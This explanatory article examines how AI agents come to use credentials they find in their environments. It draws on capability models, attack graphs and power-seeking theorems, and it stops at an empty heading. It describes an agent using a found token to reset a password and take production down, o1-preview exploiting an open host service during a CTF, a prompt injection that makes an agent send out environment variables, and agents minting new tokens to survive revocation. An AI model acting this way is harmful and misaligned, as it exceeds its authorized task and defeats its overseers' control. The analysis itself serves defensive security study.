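# Credentials and secrets in AI agents' environments: how found access widens what an agent can do

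## Agents, sandboxes and credentials

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act on a computer system over many steps. The computers agents work on often hold passwords, access tokens and API keys (strings that identify a program to a service). An agent that can read one of these can usually use it, and can then make changes in systems outside its task. Security engineers know this risk well from human intruders and malicious software. With agents it takes a less familiar form, in which there is no attack and the agent uses a key it has found because the key lets it finish the job its user gave it. Developers have reported such cases since 2024.

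A made-up example helps with the vocabulary. An online shop runs two copies of its software: a production system, which serves the customers, and a staging system, on which engineers rehearse changes. A new version of the billing program does not start on staging. An engineer opens a coding agent and types that the staging deployment of the billing program is failing, and that the agent should find out why and fix it. (To deploy a program is to put a version of it onto the machines that run it.)

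### The agent loop

The model cannot look at the staging system itself. It produces text, some of it written as commands for the shell, the program through which people operate a computer by typing. OpenAI writes of the shell tool it offers developers that a model on its own "can only propose shell commands", so another program has to run them. Anthropic calls that program the harness. According to the glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code, the harness provides file access, command execution, permission checks, and the loop that chains one action to the next.

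In the shop, the harness first sends the engineer's request to the model with a description of the available tools. The model returns a command that prints the last lines of the billing program's log. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the text so far, and sends everything back. The log shows that the program could not log in to its database, so the model's next command lists the settings the program started with. The cycle continues until the model returns a closing message instead of a command. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes this cycle in the same terms for any agent that developers build on Claude Code.

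According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, between one message from the user and the next. The engineer who made the request will probably not have read most of the commands the agent ran. Whatever a command prints, including a password, becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next command.

These commands run with the rights of the user account under which the harness runs. The operating system checks that account and has no record that a model chose the commands. If the engineer starts the agent in her own terminal, the commands run as her. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* presents this as a strength of the product, because the agent can help with anything the user can do from the command line. A company can also run the agent under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a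 person, and then the agent has the rights an administrator gave that account. Security engineers use the term ambient authority for permission that a program has because of where or as whom it runs, without anyone having granted it for the task. A harness can narrow this authority by asking the user before it runs certain commands, but then someone has to be present to answer.

### Sandboxes and environment variables

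A sandbox is an environment, usually a container or a virtual machine, that limits what an agent's actions can affect. A container is a group of programs that share the core of the host computer's operating system but have their own files, processes and network connections. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system, so it isolates the agent from the host more strongly than a container does.

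Programs inside a sandbox still need settings, such as a database's address and password. A common way to supply them is the environment variable, a named value that a program receives from the system that started it. Programs normally pass their environment variables on to the programs they start. So if the shop starts the agent's container with a database password and a cloud token among its variables, the agent can print both with one short command. Running that command would be a reasonable step when a program cannot log in to its database.

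Unless the sandbox also restricts the network, it does little to limit what an agent can do with a credential it finds. The container stops a stray command from deleting files on the host, but a request with a valid token goes over an ordinary network connection to the shop's cloud provider and takes effect on the provider's machines, outside the container.

### What a credential proves

A computer system checks such a request in two ways, through authentication and authorization. NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, and authorization as checking that this user, process or device has approval for the action it requests. A credential is data that a system accepts as proof that the holder may act. A secret is a credential, or any other data, that gives access only because few parties know it.

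Passwords, most API keys and bearer tokens work for whoever presents them. In the standard definition, from *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), anyone who has a bearer token can use it in every way that any other holder can, without proving anything further. OAuth is a widely used scheme that allows an account's owner to let a program act on the account without giving it the password. The owner approves, an authorization server issues a token that grants access of limited scope and duration, and the program sends the token with every request. If it is a bearer token, the service that receives it cannot tell from the token alone whether the request comes from the program the owner approved or from an agent that found the token in an environment variable.

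Some tokens work only for the party that received them. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify one method:

1. The program creates a pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private key.
2. When the authorization server issues a token, it ties the token to the public key.
3. With each request the program sends the token and a fresh signature, which it makes with the private key. The signature covers the type and address of the request, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
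4. The service checks the signature against the public key and refuses the request if they do not match.

If a token is bound to a private key, a copy of the token is useless by itself. This protects against theft, but less so against an agent that already works in the same environment as the token's rightful user. Fett and colleagues discuss malicious code that runs inside the legitimate program in a browser. Such code can have the program's own key sign its requests, and they think there is most likely no feasible defense at this level except to keep the code out. A coding agent can be in much the same position, even though it is not malicious code. If it can read the file that holds the private key, or run the program that signs, it can use the token despite the binding.

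### Credential scope and task scope

A credential's scope is the set of operations and resources it permits. The task scope is the set of actions that the person who set the task authorized, expressly or by clear implication. The technology does not ensure that the two match. For example, the cloud token in the shop's container might belong to the team that looks after all the servers, and staging and production might share one database server.

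| Action | Does the cloud token permit it? | Does the task authorize it? |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the billing program on staging | Yes | Yes |
| Set a new password on the shared database server | Yes | No |
| Download the backups of customer data | Yes | No |
| Correct a wrong setting in the program's code | No, this needs access to the code | Yes |

Under OAuth, the service enforces the middle column. If a request needs more rights than the token carries, Jones and Hardt specify that the service returns an "insufficient_scope" error. The service can't check the right column in the same way, because the engineer's request appears only in the agent's prompt and never reaches the cloud provider. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and products for identifying agents, write more generally that an agent with a valid token can act outside its mandate as soon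 as it has authenticated, and that current standards give the receiving service no way to tell whether the next action falls within that mandate.

Mismatches like the one in the shop arise easily because people tend to issue credentials for a role or a program that will exist for years, while a repair takes an hour. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as separate identities. The rest ran them on shared API keys (45.6%) or on credentials made for humans. These figures are second-hand and don't show how broad the keys were, but a shared key has to cover the needs of everyone who uses it, which tends to broaden its scope. Tool connections also widen access. Otsuka and colleagues report that with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, an agent that has authenticated to a server gets every tool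 on that server, with no separate check for each.

The limits of the task scope are often unclear. The engineer said "fix it" without mentioning the cloud token. But somebody put the token in the container, and restarting a program on staging is plainly part of repairing a staging deployment, so using the token for that seems fine. Resetting a password that production depends on seems to go too far, though a hurried human colleague might well do it. Much of the disagreement over particular incidents is about what a short instruction implied.

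The limits on what an agent may access are different in security tests. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, the organizers hide a string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and participants prove they broke in by producing the string. AI developers use these exercises to measure how well their models can hack. Participants are expected to find and use passwords in the target system, but the machines that host the exercise are not part of the target. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview came across a service that someone had left open on one of these host machines.

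### When an outsider wants the secret

An attacker can also get the agent to misuse the shop's credentials. He writes a bug report and hides in it an instruction to send all environment variables to an address he controls. The agent reads the report while looking for the cause of the failure, and complies. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can turn the agent into a "confused deputy". Otsuka and colleagues use that term for an agent that has authenticated correctly but uses its privileges against the wrong target because of input an attacker controls.

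Most of the large literature on agents leaking secrets deals with a different problem, in which an attacker gives the agent its purpose through hostile text in its input. The damage may look the same, but filtering out all of that text would prevent the leak. The filter would do nothing in the original example, where everything the agent read came from the engineer or the company's own machines. Incidents involving an attacker show how easily others can steer an agent. They are much weaker evidence of what an agent does with access while pursuing the task its user set, which is the subject here.

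### Access as an instrumental goal

An instrumental goal is a goal that an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Getting into the database is an instrumental goal for anyone who has to repair the billing program. Instrumental convergence is the much bigger claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as gaining resources.

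The argument predates language-model agents by more than a decade. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including one to acquire resources. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a lecture on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot that only plays chess. He said that unless its designers are very careful, it will try to break into other machines and steal resources, because more space, time, energy and matter help an agent achieve almost any goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends the argument to information, which such systems would be motivated to obtain by trading, spying or breaking in. This applies to credentials, which are information valuable only for the access they give.

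Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the instrumental convergence thesis its usual form: some instrumental aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked calling these aims "drives" because the word suggests an urge. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but nobody has a drive to do it. He also noted that an agent may do better to leave resources alone if they are hard to acquire or it cannot turn them into anything useful. His main subject was a hypothetical superintelligence that harvests planets, but the point about effort also applies to a coding agent with a cloud token. If the agent has already printed the token while doing something else, using it takes almost no effort, so difficulty gives the agent little reason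 to leave it alone.

An agent can use access that nobody gave it without seeking resources beyond what its task requires. Suppose the agent in the shop finds that the database password has expired, uses the cloud token to set a new one, and reports that staging works again. Production, which still has the old password, goes down. This is an overeager action, one that the agent took to do the user's task but that lies beyond the task's scope. The behavior was instrumental, since the agent used the access as a means to finish the task. But the agent may have treated the token's presence in its container as permission to use it, in which case it misjudged its instructions and the episode is little evidence of how it treats resources. Or it may have had clear notice that the token was off limits and used it anyway because the repair required it. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that agents would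 seek resources across many different goals and well beyond their immediate needs, and neither case shows that. Evidence for their prediction would be, for example, an agent that searches for credentials before it needs any or keeps them after the repair is done.

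## How a credential enlarges what an agent can reach

The cloud token in the shop's container gave access to far more than the staging system, and the servers behind it may hold further credentials. How far an agent could get by using one credential to reach the next depends on which credentials are stored on which systems. Computer scientists have worked on versions of this question since the 1970s.

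### States, actions and the reachable set

A state is a description of a situation, in as much detail as the question requires. An action takes the agent from one state to another, and the available actions depend on the state. The reachable set is every state the agent could bring about from its current one through any sequence of available actions. A state belongs to the set even if the agent has no reason to bring it about, because the definition doesn't depend on the agent's goals. The power-seeking theorems, which concern the value of having options, require additional assumptions about goals.

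A description of the shop's state has to include what each agent has seen, as well as the condition of the computers, such as which version runs on staging, what the database contains, and who has which password. Suppose two agents work on identical copies of the shop, and each copy has a cloud token in a file. One agent prints the file and the other doesn't. Then an engineer deletes the file from both copies. The computers are in the same condition again, but the first agent can restart a server in the cloud because it has seen the token, and the second can't. A description that covers only the computers would put both agents in the same state and get the available actions wrong for one of them.

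The state therefore needs two parts, (w, K), where w is the configuration of the systems and K is the set of secrets the agent holds. Printing the file changes the state from (w, K) to (w, K ∪ {token}). Nothing outside the agent has changed, but the agent can now take new actions. For a language-model agent, K contains the secrets in the text that the harness sends to the model and any the agent has saved where it can read them again.

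*The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (Bishop, 1988) describes a capability as a ticket that contains the address of a resource and a set of rights to it. Whoever has the ticket has the rights, with no check against a list of approved users, so Bishop calls a capability "permissions encoded as information". Because a copy works as well as the original, systems of this kind normally keep capabilities where ordinary programs can't get at them, but a bearer token in an environment variable has no such protection.

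A token enlarges the agent's reachable set when somebody puts the file containing it within reach, not when the agent reads it. From that moment the agent can read the file, so everything the token opens is already in the set. Reading the file saves a step later and secures the access in case someone deletes the file. To see what a credential adds, one has to compare the same environment with and without it.

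### Secrets, network position and ambient authority

Some access needs no secret. If the shop's database accepts every request from inside the company network, an agent on any machine in that network can use it. With ambient authority, access depends on the account the agent runs under, so the agent only has to name a file and an operation.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, explain why it matters whether a resource's name also carries permission to use it. Many systems give each resource an access control list of who may use it. Programs in these systems refer to resources by names that carry no permission, and can try any name they come across. A capability both identifies a resource and authorizes its use, so a program can't even refer to a resource it has no rights to. Miller and colleagues add that systems with access control lists generally treat a whole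 user account as one party. They knew of none that gave separate rights to individual running programs.

The different routes to access matter when someone tries to close them:

| Access through | Example in the shop | If the agent moves to another machine | How people withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A held secret | The cloud token | It usually still works | Cancel the token at the provider |
| Network position | A database open to the whole internal network | It stops, if the new machine is outside that network | Lock the database or change the network rules |
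| Ambient authority | Files that the engineer's account may read | It stops, unless the new account has the same rights | Run the agent under a narrower account |

Writers on agents often group inherited privileges with secrets that can be copied. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts for agents. Many agent frameworks run skills directly on the user's computer, where they can access environment variables, configuration files and the network connection. The paper calls this ambient authority, because a skill inherits the privileges of its host program without anyone approving each credential. The term fairly describes how the skill gets access, but a key in an environment variable is also a secret that the skill can copy, so it can be used elsewhere long after the user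 has uninstalled the skill.

One kind of access often leads to another. An agent may use the engineer's file permissions to read a token, then use the token to run commands on a second machine. It can then connect to any system that machine can reach, and it has the permissions of the account the commands run under.

### The closure procedure

Suppose the shop has a full inventory of its credentials, with what each one opens and where copies of it lie. A simple procedure then finds every resource the agent can get into:

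1. List the credentials the agent holds at the start and the resources it can use without any.
2. Add every resource that the listed credentials open.
3. Add every credential that the agent can read in the listed resources.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing new.

The result is called a closure in mathematics. If Kᵢ and Rᵢ are the credentials and resources on the list after round i, each round computes

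Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ {r : a credential in Kᵢ opens r}

Kᵢ₊₁ = Kᵢ ∪ {k : the agent can read k in some resource in Rᵢ₊₁}

The procedure always ends, because every round except the last adds at least one item from a finite inventory. If a resource requires two credentials together, such as a password and a code from a phone, the analyst adds it only after both are on the list.

For example, an agent can read and change a repository, where developers keep a program's code. Someone has left token 1 in it. Token 1 opens the build system, which turns the code into a program ready to run and holds token 2. Token 2 opens a cloud account that controls a database and its backup.

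The agent starts with the repository and no credentials. The first round adds token 1. The second adds the build system and token 2, and the third adds the cloud account, the database and the backup. The fourth adds nothing, so the procedure stops with all five resources on the list.

Suppose each resource is either intact or changed, and the agent can change any resource it gets into without changing the others. Then n such resources have 2ⁿ possible configurations.

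| Tokens present | Resources the agent can change | Reachable configurations |
|---|---|---|
| No token 1 (with or without token 2) | Repository | 2 |
| Token 1 but no token 2 | Repository, build system | 4 |
| Both | All five | 32 |

These figures count only configurations of the systems (w), not which secrets the agent holds (K). Including K would raise the last row to 38: 2 states in which the agent has read neither token, 4 in which it has read only token 1, and 32 in which it has read both.

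Removing token 1 takes away 30 of the 32 configurations, while removing token 2 takes away 28, even though token 2 looks more dangerous because it opens the cloud account. An administrator who checked only token 1's scope would see that it opens a build system and might not worry about it. How useful a credential is to an agent depends on which other credentials it leads to, and its scope doesn't show those.

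The count is a crude measure of harm, because "changed" covers both a corrected typo and a deleted customer list. It also matters which configurations become reachable. In 8 of the 32, both the database and its backup have changed, so the shop may have no good copy of its data left. The agent can reach those 8 only when both tokens are present.

### Expiry and revocation

The closure procedure only adds to its list, so it can go wrong when access ends. Suppose token 1 expires at six in the evening, and the build system holds token 2 only during a nightly build at two in the morning. The procedure still lists the cloud account, although the agent could never use token 1 to collect token 2. A single-use token that can open either of two resources, but not both, causes a subtler error. The procedure lists both resources, so the count suggests four configurations, but only three are reachable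 because the agent can't change both.

Errors of this kind overstate what the agent can reach, which a cautious defender may accept. An exact answer requires including the time and each token's validity in the state, then searching through the states. This can take a lot of computation. With 40 resources, the closure procedure has to find 40 items, while the search may have to check 2⁴⁰ configurations, more than a trillion.

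When someone revokes a token, the agent may still hold the string, but w has changed because the service no longer accepts it. Miller and colleagues describe the same thing in capability systems. Alice wants Bob to have access to a resource for now, so she gives him a capability to a forwarder, a small program that passes his requests on. When she tells the forwarder to stop, Bob still has his capability, but it no longer does anything. If Bob has shared his access with Ted, Ted loses it too, because his requests go through the same forwarder.

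If token 2 allows its holder to issue new tokens, the agent can create a token 3 and keep its access to the cloud account after the shop cancels token 2. An analyst who then reruns the procedure on the old inventory, with token 2 crossed out, will wrongly conclude that the agent can't reach the account.

### Why no general method exists

Token 3 is an example of a more general problem. In real systems, programs constantly create new accounts, files and credentials, and the rules for passing on rights can be complicated. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether an algorithm could always tell in advance if a right can spread to someone who should not have it.

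Their model is a table called an access matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file or another subject). Each cell contains the rights the subject has to the object. Commands change the table. A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, carries out a fixed list of basic operations, which can enter or delete a right or create or destroy a subject or an object. For example, a command might check that Sam owns a file and then enter "read" in Joe's cell for that file.

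A command leaks a right if it enters the right in a cell that did not contain it before. The starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Many leaks are harmless, since the owner of a file is supposed to be able to share it. To get a useful answer, Harrison and colleagues first remove from the table the subjects whom the owner trusts not to pass the right on. They count a leak even when a command enters a right and immediately deletes it, because data can move in between. Granting a token that is valid for only a few seconds is likewise a leak if that is long enough to copy another token.

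Harrison and colleagues proved that safety is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every system and every starting table. The proof uses Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. It was already known that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will reach a given final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build a protection system that imitates any Turing machine. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject has to itself. Another right marks where the machine is reading and what state it is in. Commands imitate the machine's moves by entering and deleting rights, and a command creates another subject when the machine runs off the used part of the tape. A particular right then leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm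 that decided safety for every system could therefore also decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

This does not make the five-resource example unanswerable. Harrison and colleagues note that safety can still be decided for individual cases and for restricted classes of systems, including two they describe. If no command can create anything, safety is decidable, but the problem is complete for polynomial space, so the time needed can probably grow exponentially. Safety is also decidable if each command consists of a single basic operation, though they call such systems "not terribly realistic". Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the 1976 analysis of how hard the single-operation case is. The analysis treated these systems as monotonic, which roughly means that losing a right never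 affects what can leak.

The closure procedure is easy because its inventory is fixed and finite and its rules are very simple. Never removing anything would not be enough to make it easy. According to Purdue University's lecture *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, Harrison and Ruzzo showed in 1978 that safety remains undecidable even for monotonic systems, which never remove anything.

### The take-grant model

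A system can allow unlimited creation and still be easy to analyze if its rules are simple enough. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* dates the first such result to 1976 as well, when Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system, later known as the take-grant model, whose security one can decide in time proportional to its size. The usual reference for the algorithm is Lipton and Snyder's *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (1977).

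Bishop describes it as a graph in which points stand for subjects and objects, and arrows carry the rights that one has over another. Only subjects can act, and they have four rules:

- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over something can copy for itself any right that this thing holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over something can give it a copy of any right the subject holds.
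- **Create:** a subject can make a new subject or object and give itself any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up rights it holds.

The five-resource example fits this scheme. The agent has the take right over the repository because it can read it. The repository holds token 1, so an arrow runs from the repository to the build system. The agent takes the rights over the build system from the repository, then the rights over the cloud account from the build system, then the right to change the database from the cloud account.

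In general, a subject can acquire a right over a file if someone already has that right and a suitable chain of take and grant arrows connects the subject to that holder. An algorithm can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph. Creating new things doesn't invalidate this check, because no rule produces a right over an existing thing unless somebody already has that right, so new things can only help pass it along.

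They can still be useful go-betweens. Suppose subject A has the take right over subject B, and B wants a right that A holds. B can't take it directly, because B has no take right over A. If both cooperate, B can create a mailbox with take and grant rights over it. A takes the grant right over the mailbox from B and uses it to put a copy of the wanted right there, and B takes the copy out. The test for whether a right can spread assumes that subjects will help each other in this way whenever it works. For several agents on one system, this is a worst-case assumption about their cooperation.

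Bishop's model also has separate rules for the transfer of rights and the transfer of information. If one program writes to a file and another reads it, information can pass between them although neither has gained a right. This distinction does not hold for bearer tokens, because anyone who can read a token can use it. If the build program prints its token to a log and the agent reads the log, the agent has in effect gained the token's rights. An analysis that follows only official grants of rights would miss this.

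### Attack graphs and chains of logins

The take-grant model assumes that every transfer of a right follows its rules. Intruders also exploit software mistakes, so security researchers developed attack graphs. Ammann, Pamula and colleagues, in *A Host-Based Approach to Network Attack Chaining Analysis*, describe the typical break-in as a chain of exploits, each of which sets up the next. They call this chain an attack path and the set of all possible paths an attack graph.

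Phillips and Swiler of Sandia National Laboratories described an early system of this kind in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998). It generates the graph from three inputs. A database contains known attacks, broken into small steps with the conditions each step needs. A configuration file describes the network and its machines, and an attacker profile describes the assumed attacker's tools and skill. Each point in the graph records which machines the attacker has got into, with what level of privilege, and what new capabilities the attacker has gained. The record of new capabilities is much like K, since it makes what the attacker has acquired part of the state.

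Each step gets a weight, such as its probability of success or the effort it takes, and standard shortest-path algorithms then find the attacks that take the least effort or are most likely to work. But Phillips and Swiler note that covering every possible subset of machines would be impossible even for small systems. The number of subsets again grows as 2ⁿ. Another representation records only which steps depend on which others. According to the book chapter *Attack Graph*, this loses no information as long as the attacker never loses anything already gained. The closure procedure relies on the same assumption, which fails when tokens expire.

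An intruder can move from one computer to many others using credentials alone. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) examines these "identity snowball attacks" inside a large organization. When a user logs in with Kerberos, a widely used login system, her computer stores a ticket that lets it act on her behalf without asking for her password again. An attacker who controls that computer can use the ticket on every other machine where she is an administrator. Those machines hold other users' tickets, which the attacker can use in the same way to reach more machines.

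Dunagan and colleagues built a graph that linked accounts to the machines they were logged in on, the groups they belonged to and the machines they had administrator rights on, and linked groups to the machines they had administrator rights on. The data covered 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and about 4.5 million links over eight and a half days in March 2007. They picked 1,000 machines at random from those where someone had logged in, and calculated how far an attacker could get from each. From 981 of them, the attacker could take over more than 1,000 others.

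This calculation leaves out login times and assumes the worst case, that anyone who has logged in to a machine will do so again. A second calculation makes assumptions far more favorable to the defender, that each ticket disappears right after the login and that no login recurs after the eight and a half days. From the median of 100 starting machines, the attacker could still take over more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days. Short-lived credentials didn't help much because people kept logging in and leaving new ones.

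Nobody carried out these attacks. The figures come from a single organization almost two decades ago, and they assume that an attacker with administrator rights on a machine can take it over. Dunagan and colleagues tested only some of the ways to do that. But the way the risk arose is probably still relevant. Most accounts had administrator rights on only a few machines, and each grant may have looked reasonable to the person who made it. A few very large groups and very powerful accounts connected everything. When the researchers simulated a combination of simple rules, such as restricting the most powerful accounts to one machine each, more than 240 of 1,000 starting machines still led to over 1,000 others. Ten rounds of changes chosen using the whole graph cut that number to 41.

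### What changes when the agent does the searching

All of these methods start from something people have written down. Harrison and colleagues' method requires the full set of commands, the take-grant model requires a list of every existing right, and Phillips and Swiler's method requires a database of attack steps. Dunagan and colleagues relied on data collection systems that had taken several person-years to build.

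A list of access rights may give an incomplete picture of what an agent can reach. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro criticize analyses that look only at how access rights are arranged. Programs also control access through their behavior, as Alice's forwarder does when it stops passing on requests. Ignoring that behavior can make a system look less secure than it is. With agents, a list can also make a system look more secure than it is, because it may omit credentials that an agent can find.

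A language-model agent doesn't need the inventory. It can list a directory, read a log or an old bug report, notice a string that looks like a key, and try it. Attack graphs can also reveal paths that nobody had thought of, as Phillips and Swiler stress, but every step in those paths is already in the database. An agent may find a step that is missing from the database, such as a token that a developer pasted into a comment three years ago. In the five-resource example, an analyst who doesn't know that token 1 is in the repository would calculate 2 configurations when the true number is 32.

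Human intruders search like this too, and with more experience. An agent may change the effort required, which Phillips and Swiler would represent as a weight on each step. Reading 5,000 files to find one forgotten token is tedious for a person, so a token in an obscure place used to have some protection in practice. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a single turn might come across it while looking for something else. It might also overlook a token in plain sight, but the reachable set would still include what that token allows, because the set contains everything the agent could do, including things it will never discover.

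An agent can also get access by asking people for it. It can tell an engineer that it needs access to the cloud account to finish a repair, and she may well send it a token. The safety test of Harrison and colleagues excludes subjects whom the owner trusts not to pass on the access right. Anyone applying the test to an agent would first have to decide whether the engineer is one of those trusted subjects.

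## When gaining access is the best move for an agent

Whether using a credential is an agent's best move depends on the agent's goals, which the reachable set leaves out. Since 2019, researchers have proved several theorems that assume very little about those goals. The basic idea is to count how many of an agent's possible goals are easier to achieve with more options. The theorems come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which developers train agents with numerical rewards. None of them is about credentials, but they apply to the five-resource example with little change.

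### Power as average optimal value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard model of step-by-step action, the Markov decision process. The model has finite lists of states and actions, and a probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. The agent always sees which state it is in. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Later rewards count for less, depending on a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value, and a reward two steps away for 81%.

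Let V*(s, γ) be the most reward an agent can expect to collect from state s under a reward function R. Any state looks good under some reward function, so Turner and colleagues take the average over a whole distribution of them:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state has a lot of power in this sense if an agent there could do well under many different reward functions. An action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

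In the five-resource example, suppose the agent eventually settles on one configuration and stays there, γ is very close to 1, and each configuration has an independent reward, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The agent's power is then the average size of the best reward it can reach, which is n/(n + 1) for n configurations. Without token 1, the agent can reach 2 configurations, so its power is 2/3. With token 1 alone, it can reach 4, and its power is 4/5. With both tokens, it can reach 32, and its power is 32/33, or about 0.97. Token 2 adds 28 configurations but increases power by only 0.17, because the best of four rewards is usually already high.

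A token can't make an optimal agent worse off if holding it carries no penalty, because the best of 32 configurations is at least as good as the best of any 2 of them, whatever the rewards are. The theorems support the stronger claim that, for most reward functions, the agent does strictly better by going where it has more options.

### The symmetry argument

Suppose the sandbox in this example contains only the repository. Then 2 of the 32 configurations lie inside it (either nothing has changed or only the repository has), and the other 30 lie outside. If a reward function gives 10 to the configuration in which only the repository has changed, and less to all the others, the agent does best by staying inside. Swapping that 10 with the reward for the configuration in which only the repository and the database have changed keeps the same set of reward values, but the agent then does best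 by going outside.

Turner and colleagues call the set of all such rearrangements the orbit of a reward function. They compare it to a vote in which each member of the orbit votes for whatever it makes optimal. Configurations outside the sandbox get more votes because there are more of them. Given any 32 different rewards, the highest falls outside the sandbox in 30 of every 32 arrangements, or 93.75%. The probability is the same if the rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, because each configuration is then equally likely to be the best and ties have probability zero. If all 32 configurations are equally easy to reach, the optimal policy uses token 1 in 93.75% of cases.

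The main theorem of Turner and colleagues is more general, but it doesn't provide a percentage. It covers agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited time, so the length of the journey doesn't matter. One picks two sets of long-run behaviors that are open to the agent, where a long-run behavior is a record of how often the agent is in each state in the long run. Call the sets Large and Small. There are two conditions:

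- Large must contain a copy of Small, meaning that exchanging some states for others turns every behavior in Small into one in Large.
- Any other long-run behavior that would be the single best one for some reward function must involve only states that don't occur in Large or Small.

If both conditions hold, then in every orbit at least as many reward functions favor ending up in Large as in Small. If Large also contains something beyond the copy that is uniquely best for some reward function, then in at least some orbits more reward functions favor Large than Small.

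Large can be the set of behaviors that stay in one of the 30 outside configurations, and Small the set that stay in one of the 2 inside ones. The theorem then applies, since it is easy to find a copy of Small within Large, and no other long-run behavior can be uniquely best. This second condition holds because switching between configurations never beats staying in the best of them.

This result concerns where an optimal agent ends up and doesn't always settle which action it should take first. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The second action is still optimal in two thirds of cases, because the first is a detour for most reward functions. Fetching a cloud token is likewise a detour if the fault turns out to be in the repository.

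### How the figure depends on the model

An analyst could reasonably describe the same shop more coarsely. Suppose she merges all 30 outside configurations into one state, "something outside the repository has changed", and gives it a single reward. There are now three states, and the best one lies outside in 1 case out of 3. The computers and the tokens are the same as before. Other choices lead to other figures:

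| What the model includes | Outcomes outside the sandbox | Chance that the best is outside |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 configurations, separately | 30 of 32 | 93.75% |
| Configurations and which tokens the agent has read | 32 of 38 | 84.2% |
| Token 1 but no token 2 | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| All outside configurations merged into one | 1 of 3 | 33.3% |
| No token 1 | 0 of 2 | 0% |

The result also depends on the assumption that all configurations are equally easy to reach. Suppose going outside takes extra steps, or sometimes fails, so that every outside reward shrinks to a fraction d of its value. Before this reduction, rewards again lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If either inside reward is above d, no outside reward can match it. The chance that both are below d is d². If they are, all 32 rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and d, so the best is outside in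 30 cases out of 32. The overall chance that the best reward is outside is therefore d² × 30/32. This chance drops from 93.75% to about 76% if outside rewards are reduced by 10%, and to 23% if they are halved.

Critics raised the general problem early on. Turner's *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* quotes one of them, a commenter called ofer, who objected that power depends on arbitrary choices in defining the states. He imagined a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog is part of the state, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, and all states have equal power.

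Turner used to agree, but in another version of the essay, *MDPs are not subjective*, he argues that analysts are not free to choose the model, because it is determined by how the environment works and how developers encode the agent's observations and actions. His example is the video game Pac-Man, in which a ghost can kill the player. The encoding does not in fact divide "killed by the red ghost" into an enormous number of distinguishable states. If it did, most reward functions would make it optimal to die at once.

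This answer works well for Pac-Man, where the agent sees a game screen, but less well for language-model agents. Such an agent's input includes every command it has run, much like ofer's blog. Two agents that leave the shop's computers in the same condition by different commands therefore have different inputs. If every such input could have its own independent reward, an agent confined to the repository could reach about as many outcomes as one with cloud access, just by typing different commands. Recovering the 93.75% figure requires assuming that rewards depend on the condition of the computers and not on the commands used to reach it. This assumption about goals seems reasonable for most practical work.

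### Leaving the token out

If an analyst omits token 1 from her inventory, the theorems give her no reason to expect the agent to leave the sandbox. The proofs are still correct, but they take the list of states and actions as given.

The opposite error arises when the agent doesn't know where the token is or what it opens, because an optimal policy for the full model still uses the token from the start. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery. Some policy has a person pick the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of power, which replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows about.

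On this version, an agent in the shop has a power of 2/3 before it finds token 1, and 32/33 once it knows where both tokens are and what they open. This increase comes entirely from learning, since nobody has granted the agent anything. Searching a file system can increase an agent's power even before it has a particular use for what it finds, although the search takes effort.

### Agents that are not optimal

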